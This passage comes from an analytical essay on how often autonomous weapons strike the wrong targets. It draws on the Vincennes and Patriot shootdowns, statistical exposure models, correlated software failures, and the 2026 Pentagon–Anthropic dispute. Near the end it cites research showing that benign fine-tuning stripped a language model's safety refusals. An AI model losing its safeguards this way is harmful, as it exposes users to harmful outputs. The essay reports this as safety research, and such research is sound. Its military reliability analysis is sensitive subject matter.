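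Deception undermines the statistics more seriously, because the enemy chooses what the weapon sees. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe image classifiers that fail when someone changes a single pixel. One explanation is that classifiers use patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help them classify ordinary pictures, but an adversary can alter them unnoticed. Training can make a classifier ignore such patterns, but it then becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. A manufacturer that wants the best score in tests without deception may therefore choose a seeker that is easier to fool.

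Changing a pixel in a computer file is easier than fooling a moving camera, so these laboratory results do not show how often a trick would work in the field. But an enemy needs only one trick that works. In the worked example, a single object that always fools the seeker would make a wrong strike certain if the munition searched the whole area and met no real target. The strike would waste a munition if the object were an empty decoy, but could cause a massacre if it were a bus full of people. Every munition with the same software would make the same mistake.

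Random trials will rarely find such weaknesses. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work by Uesato and colleagues, who searched for disturbances that would make a trained system fail and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. A weapons tester can similarly pay a team to try to deceive the seeker. The team can find tricks that the designers had not considered, but its success rate does not measure how often the enemy will succeed.

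### When the weapon is confident and wrong

Designers often let a weapon attack only when its software reports, say, 99% confidence. This gives less protection than it seems to, because many classifiers divide 100% among only the kinds of object they were trained to recognise. Suppose a network is trained to recognise only tanks, trucks and buses. It gives an object a score for each kind, then converts the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a combine harvester scores 6 as a tank, 1 as a truck and 0 as a bus, the network reports a 99% probability that it is a tank. That figure means only that the harvester looks far more like a tank than like a truck or bus. Designers can add a category for unknown objects, but the network still has to learn which objects belong in it.

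Engineers can check whether confidence matches accuracy by collecting all the objects that the seeker called targets with 99% confidence and counting how many really were. Even if 99% of them were, that accuracy may not hold in the field. Suppose half the objects in the test were real targets, while in the worked example there are ten look-alikes for every real target. A 99% reading from the same seeker would then be right only about 91% of the time, because it would encounter many more look-alikes for each real target. A commander who trusted the displayed figure would expect one attack in 100 to be wrong, when about one in 11 would be.

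### Whether serious accidents are unavoidable

All these estimates treat the seeker as a part that fails at some rate. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters instead begin with several small failures that combine in a way nobody expected. He thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways operators cannot see or foresee. In a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part spreads to the next with no slack in between. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

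UNIDIR expects many autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled. It points to Chernobyl, the loss of two American space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as disasters that happened despite careful design and backup systems. Military examples include the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each one is another part that can mislead operators. Williams and Yampolskiy recall that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings and confused the operators further. They think autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous mainly because a machine built to kill can do so much harm when it goes wrong.

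Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some groups run hazardous technology for years with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karl Weick and others studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where mistakes could easily kill people but rarely did. The crews trained constantly, often in simulations, and looked for problems while they were still small. Commanders set common goals and procedures, but the people closest to a problem could act on it without waiting for orders. Perrow had thought this combination nearly impossible, because tight coupling requires central control and complexity requires local judgement.

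If Perrow is right, a fleet of autonomous weapons will eventually have an accident that no one could have predicted by testing the seeker, and the best protection is to limit the harm such an accident can do. If his critics are right, the accident rate depends heavily on who operates the weapons, and a well-trained unit that reports its near misses should have far fewer accidents than a hurried one with the same equipment.

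Neither theory is easy to test, because Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation has not had its accident yet, and his critics can say that any organisation that has an accident was no longer highly reliable. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by looking at how organisations change over time. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from written procedures to save effort. They are then unprepared when an emergency requires everyone to work closely together. Scott Snook named this "practical drift" and developed the idea from a 1994 case in which American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

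Shrivastava and colleagues also object that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the system will be retired before the accident happens. How long an accident takes to happen depends on the number of launches. If a catastrophic accident happens once in 100,000 launches, an army can expect one every 1,000 years if it launches 100 weapons a year, but one every year if it launches 100,000 cheap drones a year.

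The critics' evidence also applies poorly to weapons that act alone. Aircraft carriers are safe largely because experienced people notice trouble and improvise, but nobody can do this for an autonomous weapon once it is out of contact. Good habits can still reduce errors in maintenance, planning and the decision to launch, but even these habits are at risk when an army is in a hurry. In June, US Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid revision of the American directive could leave less time for testing (Gallego, 2026). According to his office, the revision was meant partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In 2023, the Pentagon office that teaches staff to use AI responsibly had permission to hire ten people, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ.

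### The case that autonomy reduces error

None of this shows that a person would do better. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot to save his own life. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the identification is more certain. It does not become frightened or angry, and it may be able to combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin does not claim that existing weapons meet this standard, and he has supported a moratorium on their use until they do.

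Part of his case concerns deliberate crimes, such as the abuse of prisoners, and the rest is about error. If a person fires too early because he is afraid, a machine that can risk waiting should make fewer wrong attacks under the same conditions.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the US National Security Commission on AI (2021) similarly identifies mistaken target recognition as the leading cause of inadvertent engagements. It expects more accurate software to reduce these engagements and civilian deaths. The commission also warns that requiring a person to approve every step could lead commanders to use unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

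The commission says these benefits depend on people designing, testing and using the weapons properly. It also says that a weapon spending a long time in a city may need human approval more often than a similar one underwater or in space. Its argument therefore supports some autonomous weapons in some places, but gives a reviewer no reason to assume that a particular seeker makes fewer mistakes than a trained soldier.

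### USS Vincennes

Arkin's best-known example of human error is Iran Air flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship.

In fact the airliner was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded this and picked up its civilian transponder code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the equipment had worked as designed. Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. Psychologists call this "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack fit new information to that expectation and discount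 whatever contradicts it.

A machine with a rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would probably have spared the airliner. But the crew had also received a military code, which the investigators thought came from another aircraft at the airport. Software that gave this code enough weight could have made the same mistake without fear or stress. The equipment worked but was hard to use, because the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

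Another American warship, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner, and its commander judged that the plane was no threat. The two crews disagreed in similar circumstances, but two ships that relied on the same software and received the same data would probably have agreed, whether they were right or wrong.

### What a fair comparison would need

The Vincennes case shows that people can make a terrible mistake with accurate data in front of them, but we can't estimate a rate of human error from one disaster. Estimating it would require counting the times crews correctly held fire, and few of those cases become public.

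A fair test would give people and weapons the same sensor data on the same objects, the same time to decide and the same freedom not to attack. Comparing a drone's seeker with a pilot who has better pictures tests the cameras as much as the judgement. If the army would otherwise use artillery rather than a pilot, it should compare the drone with artillery.

The comparison should put the people under stress and expose both them and the weapon to bad weather and an opponent who tries to deceive them. People who identify vehicles from a quiet desk will probably do better than a tired crew under fire, and a seeker that performs well in summer may fail in snow. The comparison also needs many encounters. If people err in 2% of encounters and the weapon in 1%, a test needs about 2,300 encounters for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

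A weapon can make fewer wrong attacks than soldiers on average and still be more likely to make many at once. Suppose 100 soldiers each meet one look-alike, and each independently has a 2% chance of attacking it. They make two wrong attacks on average, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 30,000. Now suppose 100 copies of a weapon take their place, and the copies make no mistakes unless the enemy finds a trick that fools them all, which happens in one operation out of 200. The weapons average half a wrong attack per operation, a quarter of the soldiers' figure, but their chance of ten or more is 1 in 200, roughly 150 times higher. The real gap may be smaller, because soldiers share orders, training and rumours and so are not fully independent. A reviewer trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know both the average and the chance of many wrong attacks in one operation.

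The number of wrong strikes also depends on the area searched. A seeker that makes half as many wrong strikes as a person over the same area will still make five times as many as the person if the army lets it search ten times the area.

### The 2026 dispute over current models

The reliability of AI in weapons became a matter of public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The year before, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use the companies' models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

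Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said the safeguards they need do not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

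Earlier the same day, the department had said it had no interest in either use. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). Parnell also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, later gave a fuller account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said the military was developing procedures to match a weapon's autonomy to the risk. His main example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that gave the United States 90 seconds to respond. Michael said a person might be unable to tell what he was aiming at, while an autonomous interceptor would pose little risk because it would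 be firing at an incoming weapon in space. He also described a laser that would protect sleeping soldiers from drones. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions for individual cases, but he rejected them because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account.

Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's reported remarks include an error rate, so neither shows how reliable the models are. The two men may also have had different tasks in mind. Michael's interceptor would encounter few look-alikes, and the exposure model supports his view that this lowers the chance of a wrong strike, but it doesn't show that the same software could safely search a town. Amodei's claim covers frontier models, not the specialised seekers that weapons have used for decades. Judging all fully autonomous weapons together would also obscure the difference between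 a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts vehicles.

The dispute was also more about permission for future uses than about an existing weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated in April, reported that no frontier model was publicly known to be running inside an autonomous weapon. It also noted that the American directive requires human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. Parnell's promise of "human involvement" could therefore be compatible with a weapon that chooses its own targets after a commander decides to launch it.

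The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged this in two courts. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. In November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government was opposing a rehearing. The appeals court based its ruling on what Anthropic might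 do to its model, not on how often the model would mistake a target.

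## How much damage is done before the weapon is stopped

No test can show that a weapon will never mistake its target, so a reviewer also has to estimate how much harm it could do once it starts attacking the wrong things. Scharre names five factors that determine this damage potential: the weapon's inherent hazard, the delay before corrective action, how fast it attacks, how many shots it carries (its magazine depth) and how far it can reach. Inherent hazard is the harm that one wrong attack can do, which depends on the warhead, the kind of target and the surroundings. A 2,000-pound bomb is therefore more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars.

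Three of the factors give a simple estimate:

Wrong strikes = the smaller of the magazine and (strike rate × delay)

Suppose a fault makes a drone attack a wrong target every 10 minutes, and its operators need 30 minutes to stop it. It will make three wrong strikes in that time if it carries at least three missiles. The reusable drone in the worked example passes about 18.5 look-alikes an hour, so to strike a wrong target every 10 minutes it would have to misidentify about 32% of them, up from 1% without the fault.

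The average is three wrong strikes, but if they come at random intervals and the drone carries eight missiles, there is a 35% chance of four or more and an 8% chance of six or more.

A drone with eight missiles would use them all in about 80 minutes. If its operators need longer than that to stop it, or cannot reach it at all, the number of missiles it carries limits the damage. Cutting the delay from four hours to two would then save nobody, but sending the drone out with four missiles would halve the damage. If the operators can stop it in 30 minutes, shortening the delay further reduces the damage, but carrying fewer missiles makes little difference.

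A single-use munition can make only one wrong strike, so a longer delay in discovering a fault does more damage by allowing more launches. If an army launches one munition every five minutes and each flies for 2.5 hours, about 30 are in the air when the operators discover the fault. They can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

The formula gives the number of strikes, not the number of deaths. Scharre contrasts a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone armed with a pistol. The bomber might carry 20 large bombs and the drone 15 bullets, so the bomber could do far more damage with a similar number of shots. The formula also leaves out geographic reach, which affects what the weapon can hit and how soon anyone sees a pattern. People would suspect a fault if three wrong strikes hit the same valley, but they may take three strikes 200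 km apart for unrelated accidents.

### Where the delay comes from

To stop a failing weapon, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and get an order to the weapon. Suppose that, of the 30 minutes in the example, noticing takes 12, understanding takes 10, deciding takes 5 and communicating takes 3. The first wrong strike comes after 10 minutes on average, so there may be no visible sign of the failure for most of the first 12 minutes.

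People can notice a problem quickly but be slow to understand it. The pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, realised within 11 seconds of the autopilot switching off that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing until it was too late, and all 228 people on board died. On Apollo 13, the astronauts heard the bang when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and the ground controllers took 17 minutes to find the source of the trouble.

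In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighters returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a fighter, whose crew ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind its target. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. A US Navy investigation found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

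The investigation found that the crew wrongly believed two systems were working: the data link that shares aircraft positions between ships and planes, and identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends aircraft a radio query and expects a coded reply. Observers on the cruiser also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group as causes.

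The people supervising an autonomous weapon that was running out of control would have to go through the same steps, though this incident did not involve one. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order five minutes later could not have prevented either launch. A weapon that kept firing at that pace would have launched about ten missiles by then.

Operators can save time by stopping the weapon first and working out the cause afterwards. In the example, this removes the ten minutes spent understanding the problem and cuts the wrong strikes from three to two. However, operators will sometimes stop a weapon that was working properly, which is a small loss for a drone hunting trucks but could be fatal for a ship under missile attack.

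A person can intervene within seconds when they have a clear picture and only one weapon to watch. Scharre retells an incident from the 1999 Kosovo war, when an American crew used a bomb's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the bomb into an empty field. He was already steering the bomb, whereas someone supervising 20 drones would first have to work out which one was failing and take control of it.

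### When the link is jammed

The officer could save the church only because his radio link worked. An enemy will usually jam most heavily around the things he most wants to protect, so the weapon is most likely to lose contact with its supervisor there. It is also most likely to need supervision there, because the enemy is likely to put his decoys in the same area and the attacking army may know least about what else is in it.

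The link's average reliability can hide this. Suppose the drone with eight missiles has a working link 90% of the time. When a fault begins, the drone makes three wrong strikes if the operators can reach it and eight if they cannot. If faults are no more common under jamming than at other times, the average is 3.5 wrong strikes per fault. If 80% of faults begin while the enemy is jamming the link, the average is seven.

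Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it holds its fire, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it keeps attacking, nobody can stop it until the link returns, which may not happen during the mission. Armies want autonomy partly because jamming defeats remote control, so they have a strong reason to let the weapon keep attacking. If the weapon is designed that way, a reviewer should calculate its damage potential as if nobody were supervising it, even if it is described as supervised in its documents.

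### When people trust the machine too much

A working link does not help if the person at the other end accepts whatever the computer reports. US Army researchers quoted by Scharre describe this tendency, known as automation bias, as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", which in effect hands control to the machine.

Suppose a semi-autonomous weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, ten of them on wrong targets. An attentive operator who catches nine of the errors lets one wrong strike through. If months of correct proposals have made him less careful and he catches only one, he lets nine through, even though the weapon and the rule requiring his approval are the same.

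A more accurate weapon can make this problem worse. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, an operator may approve targets for weeks without seeing a mistake, and any doubts about the machine will nearly always prove unfounded. There will still be fewer wrong strikes overall if the weapon's accuracy improves faster than the operator's attention declines, but the operator adds less protection than it seems.

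Telling operators to distrust the machine does not solve the problem, since the crew of USS Vincennes had correct data and still shot down an airliner. Operators are most useful when they can check something the computer has not already interpreted for them. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases, divides the work this way. Its software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, which it tracks more precisely than people can. Before authorising the gun to fire, a person verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

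### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of the Patriot, an American ground-based missile defence system, had much less to check. The Patriot's computers classify objects in the sky and display the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice shot down allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which, like the HARM, home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

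#### The British Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 (early on the 23rd, local time). According to the official British account, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their IFF query got no reply, and with about one minute to decide, they fired.

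The missile killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributing factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and engage early, with a focus on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

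The battery was also poorly connected because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider airspace picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. They could send encrypted IFF queries, but they had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

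The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for an aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

The American investigation put more weight on the failed transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that this fault led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the self-defence rules, but it counted those rules among the causes. Both findings can be true, in which case the crew killed two allies while doing what it had been taught.

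#### The American F/A-18

After the first shootdown, the Army kept Patriot systems on standby to prevent automatic engagements. But on 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

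Scharre gives a different account, based partly on correspondence with an Army researcher. In his version, the battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator switched the system from standby to "ready", not knowing or forgetting that it was in a mode that would make it fire at once. The missile it fired then hit the F/A-18, perhaps because the missile's own seeker found the aircraft near the false track.

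The accounts disagree on whether a person ordered the launch or triggered it by mistake. In both versions, people responded to a missile that was not there, and nobody had an independent view that could correct them. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

#### How rare the error was, and what changed

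The Patriots made only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of only about one in 20,500, but there were so many more friendly flights than enemy missiles that even a rare mistake made up a large share of the attacks. A crew looking at a missile symbol needed to know the 18% figure, and their training to trust the system did not prepare them for it.

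The Army's own review found another weakness in the training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations. The RAF commander who reviewed them added that aircraft should test their IFF with a control authority after take-off and that the cockpit should warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. In 2004 the ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control of the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in exercises, and safe corridors for returning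 aircraft. Scharre writes that the Army has since corrected the Patriot's problems and now trains its operators on similar scenarios.

Mistakes of this kind still happen. In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake. According to unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, the error may have had little to do with automation.

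Scharre uses the Patriot cases to argue that people are valuable even when they fail to prevent the first error. The operators regained control after each shootdown, while a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. The second shootdown is a reason for caution about this argument, because it happened 11 days after the first, when a precaution meant to prevent another was already in place. But it probably had a different cause, and the precaution may well have prevented more losses like that of the Tornado.

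### One flaw in every copy

All the Patriot batteries had similar software, so the broad criteria that fit the Tornado could have fit other aircraft too. Scharre thinks this is a major difference between weapons and people, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

If 100 operators each err independently 1% of the time, the chance that ten or more err at once is about 1 in 13 million, the same as for the 100 weapons with independent faults. A 1% chance of a flaw shared by all 100 weapons also gives an average of one failure, but if the flaw occurs, all 100 fail together.

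The figure for the operators is a best case, because people protect against mass failure only if they form their judgements separately, and they influence one another. At Karbala, by Central Command's account, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake within seconds, and each strengthened the others' confidence. Suppose that in one operation in 100, a false report raises every operator's error rate to 20%. The chance of ten or more errors is then also about 1%, although such an operation would typically produce about 20 errors instead of 100.

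The delay also matters more when many copies of a weapon share a flaw. If 100 drones begin to fail together, each making a wrong strike every 10 minutes, they make about 300 wrong strikes in half an hour. If each carries eight missiles and nobody can contact the drones to stop them, they make 800 before they run out.

#### Using several designs

An army can reduce the largest possible failure by buying several designs. Suppose it buys 25 weapons of each of four designs, and each design independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all its copies fail. The average is still one wrong attack per operation.

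| Wrong attacks in one operation | One design | Four independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 1% | 3.9% |
| 50 or more | 1% | 0.06% (1 in 1,700) |
| All 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

Whether four designs are better than one depends on how many wrong attacks count as a catastrophe. If 25 are enough, using four designs makes a catastrophe about four times as likely, because there are four chances for something to go wrong. If it takes 50, using four makes a catastrophe about 17 times less likely. The reviewer needs to set the threshold before choosing between them.

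The calculation also assumes that the designs have nothing important in common, but four manufacturers may train their models on the same pictures or buy the same sensor. If half of each design's 1% risk comes from something they all share, the chance that all 100 weapons fail together is about 1 in 200, only half the chance with a single design. Similarly, the tsunami that came over the flood walls at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

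#### Releasing the weapons in stages

Staggered release means launching a few weapons first and checking the results before launching more. If the army launches ten of its 100 weapons and the flaw shows immediately, there are ten wrong attacks instead of 100.

Operators have to leave more time between launches than they need to discover and act on a fault. If they launch ten weapons every ten minutes but need 30 minutes to react, they will have launched about 30 before they stop. They must also be able to see what the first weapons hit, which is difficult with munitions that destroy themselves.

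Some flaws will not show up in the first group. If a flaw gives each weapon a one-in-ten chance of failing, there is a 35% chance that the first ten will all perform correctly. The other 90 would then make nine wrong attacks on average. A flaw that appears only in snow or at dusk could pass every check made on a clear morning, and an enemy who has found a way to fool the weapons may wait to use it until most of them are in the air. In a staggered attack, the attacker also loses surprise, and the defender can deal with ten weapons at a time.

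### When opposing weapons react to each other

Two weapons can also cause an accident together when each is following its own rules. In one small case soon after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, destroying the radar but killing nobody. A human made the decision to fire from the aircraft, and the exchange ended there. If both sides had been autonomous and programmed to return fire, the exchange might have continued.

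Scharre's main analogy is the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. A report by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the market, traced the start to a program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react, responded to the sale and drove prices down further. Other researchers have disputed this explanation, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. The analyses Scharre reviews agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

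Opposing weapons could form a similar loop. If each attack provokes an average of 0.8 attacks in reply, because some are missed or ignored, one mistaken attack leads to about five in all before the exchange dies out. If each attack instead provokes 1.2, the exchange grows, and the 20th round of replies has 38 attacks. With ten seconds between rounds, reaching that round takes three minutes and 20 seconds, less than the Navy's delay in the Red Sea.

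Neither army can measure beforehand how much damage a weapon will do before it is stopped, because that depends on both sides' software and each side keeps its software secret. A weapon may pass every test alone and still escalate when it meets an opponent whose rules its own side has never seen. Making its behaviour easier to predict may not help, since the enemy could then provoke it on purpose.

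The analogy with trading programs exaggerates the danger in some ways. Drones and missiles need time to travel, while trading programs can respond in a fraction of a second. Weapons also run out of ammunition, and far fewer of them are likely to be in contact at once.

In other ways, errors are harder to contain in war than in markets. After the flash crash, regulators expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 halts took effect across several exchanges. Every trader has to obey a halt, whichever program caused the fall. Two armies at war have no common authority that can stop them both at once, and nobody can undo a strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

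An army can program its weapons to stop after a set number of attacks and wait for a person, but it cannot make the enemy's weapons do the same. If the enemy's weapons keep firing during the pause, the side that stopped may lose its weapons, so each army has a reason to have its weapons stop later or not at all.

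## What changes when the weapon learns during operation

The estimates so far assume that the weapon in the air runs the software that engineers tested. This is true of a frozen model, but a model that learns during operation keeps changing its parameters between attacks. Parameters are the numbers, often millions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how a model classifies what the sensors pick up.

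An army can also update the model between missions. Engineers label the objects in recordings from earlier flights, retrain the model and test the new version before launch. They might do this every week, but the model would stay fixed during each flight.

A weapon with a frozen model can still change through the data it stores. For example, a drone could keep a list of vehicles it has classed as hostile and consult it on later passes, so one early mistake would affect every later decision about that vehicle. A reviewer should treat any stored data that alters what the weapon will attack as learning during operation, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

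### What is known about weapons in use

The best physical evidence is the code that investigators recovered from Russian drones of the type that struck Zaporizhzhia. The code lists classes of objects to attack, as one would expect of a frozen model. The published accounts neither mention learning in flight nor rule it out.

Updating weapons between missions is official policy in the United States. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour soon after someone notices it. This requirement is good evidence of what the department wants, but not of how often units reprogram their weapons.

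There is no well-documented public case of a fielded weapon that retrains its own targeting model during a mission. Colijn and Podar warn that self-adaptive weapons could change their own settings faster than operators can follow, but they argue from hypothetical scenarios. The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that no such weapon exists, because armies keep their targeting software secret.

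Learning on a very small scale may already be common in target tracking. Many video trackers keep updating their stored picture of an object so that they can follow it when it turns or moves into shadow. If a tracker following a truck slips onto the wall behind it, the tracker updates the picture with the wall and then follows the wall. The risk is small if an operator has marked the target and the lock lasts only a few seconds, but it would grow with a longer flight.

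### The worked example with a changing error rate

The loitering munition in the worked example passes about 46 look-alikes over its 4,625 km². If its misidentification rate stays at 1% and there is no real target in the area, its chance of a wrong strike is 37%. If it learns in flight and the rate rises evenly from 1% to 2%, the average rate is 1.5%, L goes from 0.46 to 0.69, and the chance of a wrong strike is 50%. If the rate falls evenly to 0.5% instead, the chance is 29%.

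Tests before launch cannot show whether a munition will get better or worse, because the two kinds are identical at takeoff. A single flight would not reveal much either, because over 46 look-alikes, a rising error rate adds only about a quarter of a wrong strike, on average, compared with a steady one.

If learning can only improve or worsen the weapon's performance, it has to improve it on about 63% of flights just to keep the chance of a wrong strike at 37%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the chance rises to about 40%. These figures depend on the assumed rates, but they show that learning could help on most flights and still raise the chance of a wrong strike, so a manufacturer's claim that it "usually helps" would not be enough.

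A longer flight gives bad learning more time to build up. If the reusable drone's error rate rises by one percentage point every 2.5 hours, it reaches 5.8% by the end of the 12-hour patrol. Given enough missiles, the drone makes about 7.5 wrong strikes per patrol on average, compared with 2.2 if the rate stays constant.

### How learning can raise the error rate

The most basic problem is that the weapon no longer runs the model that was tested. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) took a version of Llama 2, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, and retrained it on a public collection of ordinary instructions, none of them meant to weaken the refusals. The share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A language model is not a target seeker, but the experiment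 shows that harmless-looking new data can undo a safety feature that earlier tests had confirmed.

#### Learning from mistakes

A weapon that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate takes about 2,300 encounters at each rate (see the section on test statistics). A drone that compared two seeker settings with these error rates would make about 69 wrong strikes before it could reliably identify the better one. It would also need someone to tell it which strikes were wrong.

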